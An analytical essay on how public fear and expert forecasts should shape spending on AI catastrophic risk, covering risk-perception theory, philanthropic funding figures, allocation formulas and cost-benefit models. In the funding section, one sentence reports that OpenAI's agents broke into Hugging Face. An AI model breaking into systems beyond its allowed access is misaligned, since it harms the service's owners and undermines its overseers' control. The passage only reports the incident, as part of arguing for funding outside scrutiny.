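Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) argues that mental shortcuts and social pressure distort public fear, and that expert regulators with some protection from politics should compare the costs and benefits of each policy. In his reply to critics, Sunstein uses "misfearing" to mean both fearing things that pose little danger and neglecting serious risks, so cost–benefit analysis might support spending more on pandemics and less on cleaning up old waste dumps. He accepts that officials should respect people's values, but does not think it undemocratic to ignore their factual mistakes.

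Slovic thinks this underestimates the public. His article *The Psychology of risk* sets out the view that risk doesn't exist "out there" to be measured. Deaths are real, but someone has to decide whether to count only deaths, and whether all deaths count equally. Suppose a town can afford either to make a climbing route safer, which would save three climbers a year, or to clean up a factory's emissions, which would save two residents. Counting deaths favours the climbing route. A resident who knows the figures might still choose the factory, because climbers accept the danger and enjoy the climb, while the factory's neighbours never agreed to the pollution and its owners keep the profits.

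Lay people's ratings of risk often reflect these concerns about consent and fairness, as well as dread. Slovic considers choosing a definition of risk an exercise of power, because different definitions favour different policies. He also thinks that emotions and political outlook influence scientists, particularly at the limits of their knowledge.

Kahan argues that people tend to form beliefs about how dangerous an activity is that fit their opinion of the activity itself. Someone who admires private enterprise may doubt that an industry is dangerous, while someone who resents its wealth and power may readily believe that it is. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan calls Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher" model and contrasts it with the "rational weigher" model, in which people weigh risks and benefits sensibly. Kahan thinks both models overlook that disputes about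 risk are also disputes about how people ought to live.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), replying to Sunstein in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that cultural outlook affects experts' judgements too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular fears as errors of reasoning. Kahan and colleagues do offer one defence of Sunstein's approach, which is that technical analysis may keep the peace by letting a government regulate guns or nuclear power without declaring one group's way of life better than another's.

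Sunstein is right that a factual belief doesn't become true because it expresses someone's values. If regulators defer to a popular mistake about whether a chemical causes premature births, children may suffer. But Slovic and Kahan are right that expert analysis contains value judgements of its own. An analyst who puts a price on a life, or decides how much future generations count, has made a moral choice that training in statistics doesn't qualify anyone to make for the public.

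### What should a government do?

The sensible response depends on what people disagree about and how good the evidence is.

| Question | Type | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Do mosquitoes spread Ebola? | Fact, with good evidence | Follow the specialists and explain why |
| How likely is a nuclear catastrophe by 2045? | Fact, with little feedback | Plan for a range of estimates |
| Is extinction much worse than losing 80% of humanity? | Value | Leave it to public debate and elected representatives |
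| Should a president be able to order a nuclear strike alone? | Both | Ask experts about the effect on risk, and let the legislature decide who should have the power |

The last question shows why experts can't simply overrule the public. Nuclear specialists expected only a small reduction in risk from ending the president's sole authority, but most Americans wanted Congress to have a say in at least some cases. The public may overestimate how much safer this would make them, which an expert's estimate could correct. Or they may think no one person should have such power, whatever the effect on risk, and an estimate of the risk can't show that belief to be wrong.

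Governments can often find out whether the public disagrees with experts about the facts or about how much risk to accept. When most Americans wanted to quarantine returning Ebola health workers in 2014, a pollster could have told half of the respondents that people with Ebola aren't contagious before they have symptoms, then asked everyone about quarantine. If support had been much lower in the informed group, many supporters in the other group would probably have been mistaken about how Ebola spreads. If support had been the same in both groups, people might have distrusted the information or wanted to avoid even a tiny risk. Officials would still have had to weigh that wish against the freedom of nurses who posed almost no danger.

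Pollsters could run a similar test for AI by asking separate groups whether they would support slower development if the chance of a global catastrophe were 10%, 1% or 0.01%. If support fell steeply with the probability, better forecasts could settle much of the argument. If support hardly changed, people might object to companies taking such a risk without their consent, or they might be as insensitive to small probabilities as the people in Sunstein's insurance studies. Asking each person about all three probabilities, and then for their reasons, would help to distinguish these explanations.

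## What does the gap imply for spending on AI risk?

An official who can't tell whose forecast is right still has to set a budget. Besides a probability, she needs to know what money can achieve and how much others already spend. When she divides a fixed sum among several threats, those two factors can matter more than whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% or 12%.

### Who pays for AI safety now?

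The best figures are for philanthropy, where the largest funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing more people and organisations into the field). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

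The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, covers 11 funders. Many of its figures are rough estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Funder's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimated share of $1bn for all causes |
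| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Funder's plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Funder's plan |
| Six smaller funders | about $30m | about $50m | Mostly estimates |

The total is about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Some money is counted twice because a few of these funders give to one another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is also higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it includes all public grants from two funds that cover more than technical work. Commitments can also be spread over several years. For example, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive its latest $68 million from Coefficient over three years.

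Government institutes are much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, and in 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart.

Companies may spend more than either, but nobody has a reliable total, partly because it is hard to decide what to count. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, also makes it easier to sell. Staff numbers are also a poor guide to spending, because computing power accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Companies' promises can be unreliable too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but *Fortune* reported the next year that the research team had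 received far less.

Much more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity.

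Most of that money may go to other causes. In 2026, Coefficient committed $1 billion to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, about as much as it expected to commit to AI safety. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced much more for the next two years. Even grants with "AI" in their name may have little to do with catastrophes. For example, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 local nonprofits that provide services, arts and journalism.

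Money from AI fortunes can also disappear when AI shares fall. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on the AI system Claude's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. Another replied that safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is partly right, but outside scrutiny would still need funding. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it depends on Coefficient's grants.

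### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a donor wants to divide a fixed budget among several threats, and each further dollar spent on a threat does less good than the one before. A simple way to express this is to assume that spending *x* on a threat lowers its probability by

p × t × ln(x/m),

where *p* is the probability without the spending, *t* is tractability (how easily money reduces the risk) and *m* is the minimum needed to get started. Each doubling of the budget then removes the same fraction of the original risk, about 0.69*t*. If *t* is 0.05, raising spending from $100 million to $200 million removes about 3.5% of the risk, and removing another 3.5% costs $200 million more.

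The next dollar lowers the probability by *pt/x*. If this figure is higher for nuclear war than for AI, the donor should move a dollar from AI to nuclear war, and should keep doing so until the two are equal. In the best budget, *pt/x* is therefore the same for every threat, which means that *x* is proportional to *pt*. The share for threat *i* is

share(i) = p(i) × t(i) ÷ the sum of p × t for all the threats.

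The 2022 tournament's median probabilities of a global catastrophe by 2100 illustrate the rule. If all the threats are equally tractable, the shares of spending depend only on the probabilities. The last two columns replace the superforecasters' estimate for AI with the AI experts' estimate.

| Threat | Superforecasters | Share | AI experts' figure for AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 50% | 4% | 22% |
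| AI | 2.13% | 27% | 12% | 67% |
| Biological threats | 1.8% | 23% | 1.8% | 10% |

This is an illustration, not a recommended budget. It changes only the AI estimate, although nuclear specialists also gave higher figures than superforecasters did, at least for extinction.

How effectively money reduces a risk can matter more than the dispute about probability. The next table shows AI's share of the budget if a dollar spent on AI risk is more or less effective than one spent on the other threats.

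| AI's tractability relative to the others | AI's share at 2.13% | AI's share at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 4% | 17% |
| Equal | 27% | 67% |
| Ten times | 79% | 95% |

Disagreement about tractability can affect spending on AI risk more than disagreement about its probability. The AI experts' estimate of 12% is 5.6 times the typical superforecaster's. But someone who accepts 12% and thinks AI risk is only a tenth as tractable as the other threats would give it a smaller share of spending than a typical superforecaster who thinks all the threats are equally tractable. Disagreements that large are plausible, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Specialists have estimated the effect of particular policies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but seldom the effect of funding.

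The example also leaves out existing spending, which can change the answer even more. The rule divides total spending, so a donor with new money should look for the threat that is furthest below its share. Private funding is roughly $1.8 billion a year for AI and $30 million for nuclear war. If the superforecasters' probabilities are right and the two risks are equally tractable, the next dollar would do about 110 times as much good on nuclear war as on AI. With the AI experts' 12%, it would do 20 times as much.

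But those figures count only private money. If the roughly $95 billion a year that the United States spends on nuclear forces is also counted as spending to prevent nuclear war, the next dollar does about 28 times as much good reducing AI risk as it does preventing nuclear war. The donor's decision therefore depends on whether she thinks deterrence works, which she can't judge from a survey of AI researchers.

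The rule also doesn't account for how severe each catastrophe would be. A donor who cares only about extinction would give AI about four-fifths of the budget, even using the superforecasters' estimates. This may be one reason the superforecasters assigned AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely.

The calculation also treats the threats as separate, although AI could make an engineered pandemic more likely. It leaves out the possibility that some safety research may make AI more useful and speed up its deployment. And the logarithmic formula can't hold for very large amounts of spending, because it would eventually make the probability negative.

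### What ordinary cost–benefit analysis supports

How large a budget should be is a separate question from how to divide it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to answer it for the US government, using the method the government already applies to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the tournament's.

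They start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They then propose preventive measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.

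If 5 billion of at most 9 billion people die, each American's chance of dying in the catastrophe is at least five in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

0.00055 × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million per life ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The last step discounts the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make the package look worse. The $7 million is the lowest official value of a life they found, and 7% is the highest official discount rate. With their preferred inputs (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Neither calculation counts future generations' interest in existing.

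The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit today's evidence, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were half what they assume. With their preferred value of life and discount rate, a reduction of 0.025 points would be enough.

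The package is also mostly about pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring waste water for new pathogens. Nuclear war and AI get at most $10 billion each. As with counterterrorism, the package can be worth its cost on average even if one of its programmes isn't.

The AI part passes easily, though, because it costs only $10 billion. On the cautious inputs, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is only 0.15% of Ord's estimate of the risk from AI over a decade. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction caused by AI is about 0.05% per decade. Even if AI posed no other catastrophic risk, the spending would have to remove only about 3% of that risk. The experts and superforecasters can therefore disagree about AI and still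 support a budget of this size.

But $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, and philanthropists expect to commit more than that in 2026. Shulman and Thornley's figures were a strong argument for more AI safety funding when the US National Science Foundation's $20 million in grants counted as a promising step. Supporters of more funding now have to show that the next $1 billion would also pass the test. The original calculation doesn't show this, though the next $1 billion may well pass because the test is so easy.

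Another objection is that official values of life come from small, familiar risks, such as the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. Nobody knows whether those values apply to the death of most of humanity. Cost–benefit analysis also doesn't appeal much to voters, but that matters less, because officials can use it to choose programmes while politicians defend them in other terms.

### Could AI risk justify a share of GDP?

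In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) supports spending far more on AI risk. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk arrives within 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year, provided that the spending reduces the risk.

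Jones then builds a model in which money works only partly. Total spending *x* reduces the chance of extinction to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the chance without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. The optimal *x* is the one at which the added chance of survival from another dollar of spending is worth as much to people as the dollar of consumption they give up.

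| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing inputs at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion a year, or 160 times the philanthropic total for 2026. These results ignore future generations. Counting a future population only as large as today's raises the baseline budget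 to 29.5% of GDP.

Jones's answer depends much more on the probability than Shulman and Thornley's does. With the other inputs at their baseline values, optimal spending in his model is 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 0.5%, but zero for a risk below about 0.24%. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.39% per decade, for which the formula gives about 5.6% of GDP. For the superforecasters' 0.05%, it gives zero. Choosing between the two groups would change optimal US spending by about $1.6 trillion a year.

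The budget of zero shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from the shape of Jones's curve, in which the first dollars do only slightly more good than later ones. On the baseline inputs, the $1.8 billion from philanthropists would remove about 0.004% of the removable risk. If some cheap projects do much better, such as testing dangerous models before release, they are worth funding even when a huge programme isn't. The logarithmic rule assumes the opposite, that the first dollars are extremely valuable. Neither curve is based on data about AI safety, so the very large budget and the budget of zero are both much less certain than they look.

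It is also hard to see how AI safety research could use $290 billion a year soon. Coefficient says that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A sudden increase in funding might mostly raise salaries. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 suggests a different kind of spending, because most of the cost of the pandemic response was economic activity that people gave up. Slowing AI development could likewise cost several per cent of GDP without requiring more researchers. But it would also delay medical benefits, and Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept quite large risks from AI if it also reduced mortality.

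*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that research like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people. It argues that economists should ask what incentives such a system would have to help or harm us. This is a reason to lower the probability of harm in Jones's model rather than to reject the model. Jones's risk also includes people who use AI to design a virus, whose wish to do harm doesn't depend on the system's incentives.

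Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion to Jones. They calculate that even if the risk is only about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, and they call the current underinvestment "colossal". But they assume the money would make AI's benefits certain, so their figure is the most that complete safety, which no research programme can offer, could be worth.

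### What public concern can tell a funder

None of these calculations uses the share of people who are worried about AI. That share is weak evidence of the probability, because people could be worried whether or not the risk is high. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. She expects most people to be worried with 90% probability if it is, and with 70% probability if it isn't. Learning that most people are worried should raise her estimate only to

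0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

She should raise it even less if campaigners helped create the concern. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was funding coverage of AI. The coverage may be accurate, but someone who treats both the specialists' warnings and the resulting public worry as evidence is partly counting the same evidence twice.

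Public opinion deserves much more weight when it expresses values, such as most Americans' willingness to slow AI development for the sake of safety standards. Shulman and Thornley also give values a role. They think governments should fund refuges that could help civilisation recover from a catastrophe, but only as far as citizens are willing to pay for something that would do little for people alive today.

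Public concern can also help a donor predict where other people's money will go. Congress approved billions of dollars for Ebola within three months of the first diagnosis in Dallas, so a donor who paid for hospital equipment in October 2014 might have bought what the government was about to buy anyway. Fear doesn't always attract money, as the small private budget for nuclear risk shows. It seems to attract money most reliably when there is a recent event and an obvious thing to buy. For AI, this suggests it will be easier to fund protection against the last incident than against a disaster that hasn't happened.

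Laws need public support more than grants do. A philanthropist can fund research that most people have never heard of, but a legislature is unlikely to make companies test their models if voters don't care. Before the 2026 US midterms, a political committee called Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee received no new donations in the third quarter, while committees that favour AI safety had become major funders. It also describes voters as wanting regulation. This concern could affect far more money than philanthropists give, because a law can require companies to pay for safety.

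### Does attention go to the wrong harms?

More public concern about AI might not lead to more work on preventing catastrophes, because people might want protection from fraud, job losses and harm to children, and governments might spend money on that instead. Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or no headlines. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

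The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but rated those harms as 0.36 points more likely. After a correction for the large number of tests, both differences could be due to chance. The third and largest experiment found almost no difference on either measure.

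The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm at once. They are much weaker evidence about spending, because they measured attitudes after a few minutes of reading. Parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so they may have to choose between the two harms.

The results also suggest that catastrophic risks are more likely to lose the competition. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If campaigners follow that advice, they may win more support for laws about jobs and mental health than for research on controlling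 advanced AI.

Events in the United States in October 2026 fit both possibilities. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that in the same week a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Governments were able to address visible harms and possible catastrophes at once, though we can't tell from this how they will divide their budgets.

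Philanthropic funding for AI safety roughly tripled in 2026, when public concern was also high. But Coefficient attributes its own increase to the faster arrival of powerful AI and an expected wave of new donations, not to opinion polls. More money doesn't necessarily make a problem less neglected, because neglectedness also depends on how much people could usefully spend. If AI becomes more dangerous or makes new kinds of research possible, useful opportunities could grow as fast as the funding. To measure the effect of public concern, researchers could sort new laws and budget lines by the harm they address, then compare places where concern rose quickly with places where it didn't.

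### The case for resilience

Some spending helps with both visible harms and catastrophes. Stronger computer security, for example, protects bank customers from fraud and power stations from sabotage. This overlap supports the argument for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They would treat alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, as only one part of a broad set of defences.

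Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, making one company's model safe won't stop somebody from misusing another, and attempts to restrict the technology to a few trusted parties will eventually fail. Society would then need defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. They also think that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI's capabilities improve. That would leave time to build those defences, but only if institutions reform.

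Resilience is attractive to an official who doesn't know which forecast to believe. Faster vaccine production helps against a pandemic whether the pathogen came from a market, a laboratory or a terrorist who designed it on a computer. Experts and superforecasters also agree far more about smaller AI disasters than about extinction. Backup systems for hospitals and power grids would help with the infrastructure failures and cyberattacks that both groups most often expect.

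It is hard to check whether resilience is the most neglected defence. Coefficient had committed a little over $150 million to biosecurity by its 2026 update, compared with the more than $1 billion it expected for AI safety over the full year. But governments also pay for hospitals, flood defences and computer security, and there is no agreement on how much of that counts as spending on resilience. Kapoor and colleagues, who have just founded a research organisation to work on these questions, give no spending comparison to support the claim.

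Resilience also offers the least protection against the danger that most worries some AI specialists. Spare generators and vaccine factories can limit the damage from an accident or an attack, but they may be little help against a system that can outthink the people who run them. The more likely someone considers that outcome, the more of their budget they should put into alignment and control rather than resilience. An official who is unsure has good reason to fund both, starting with projects that would be worth their cost even without an AI catastrophe.
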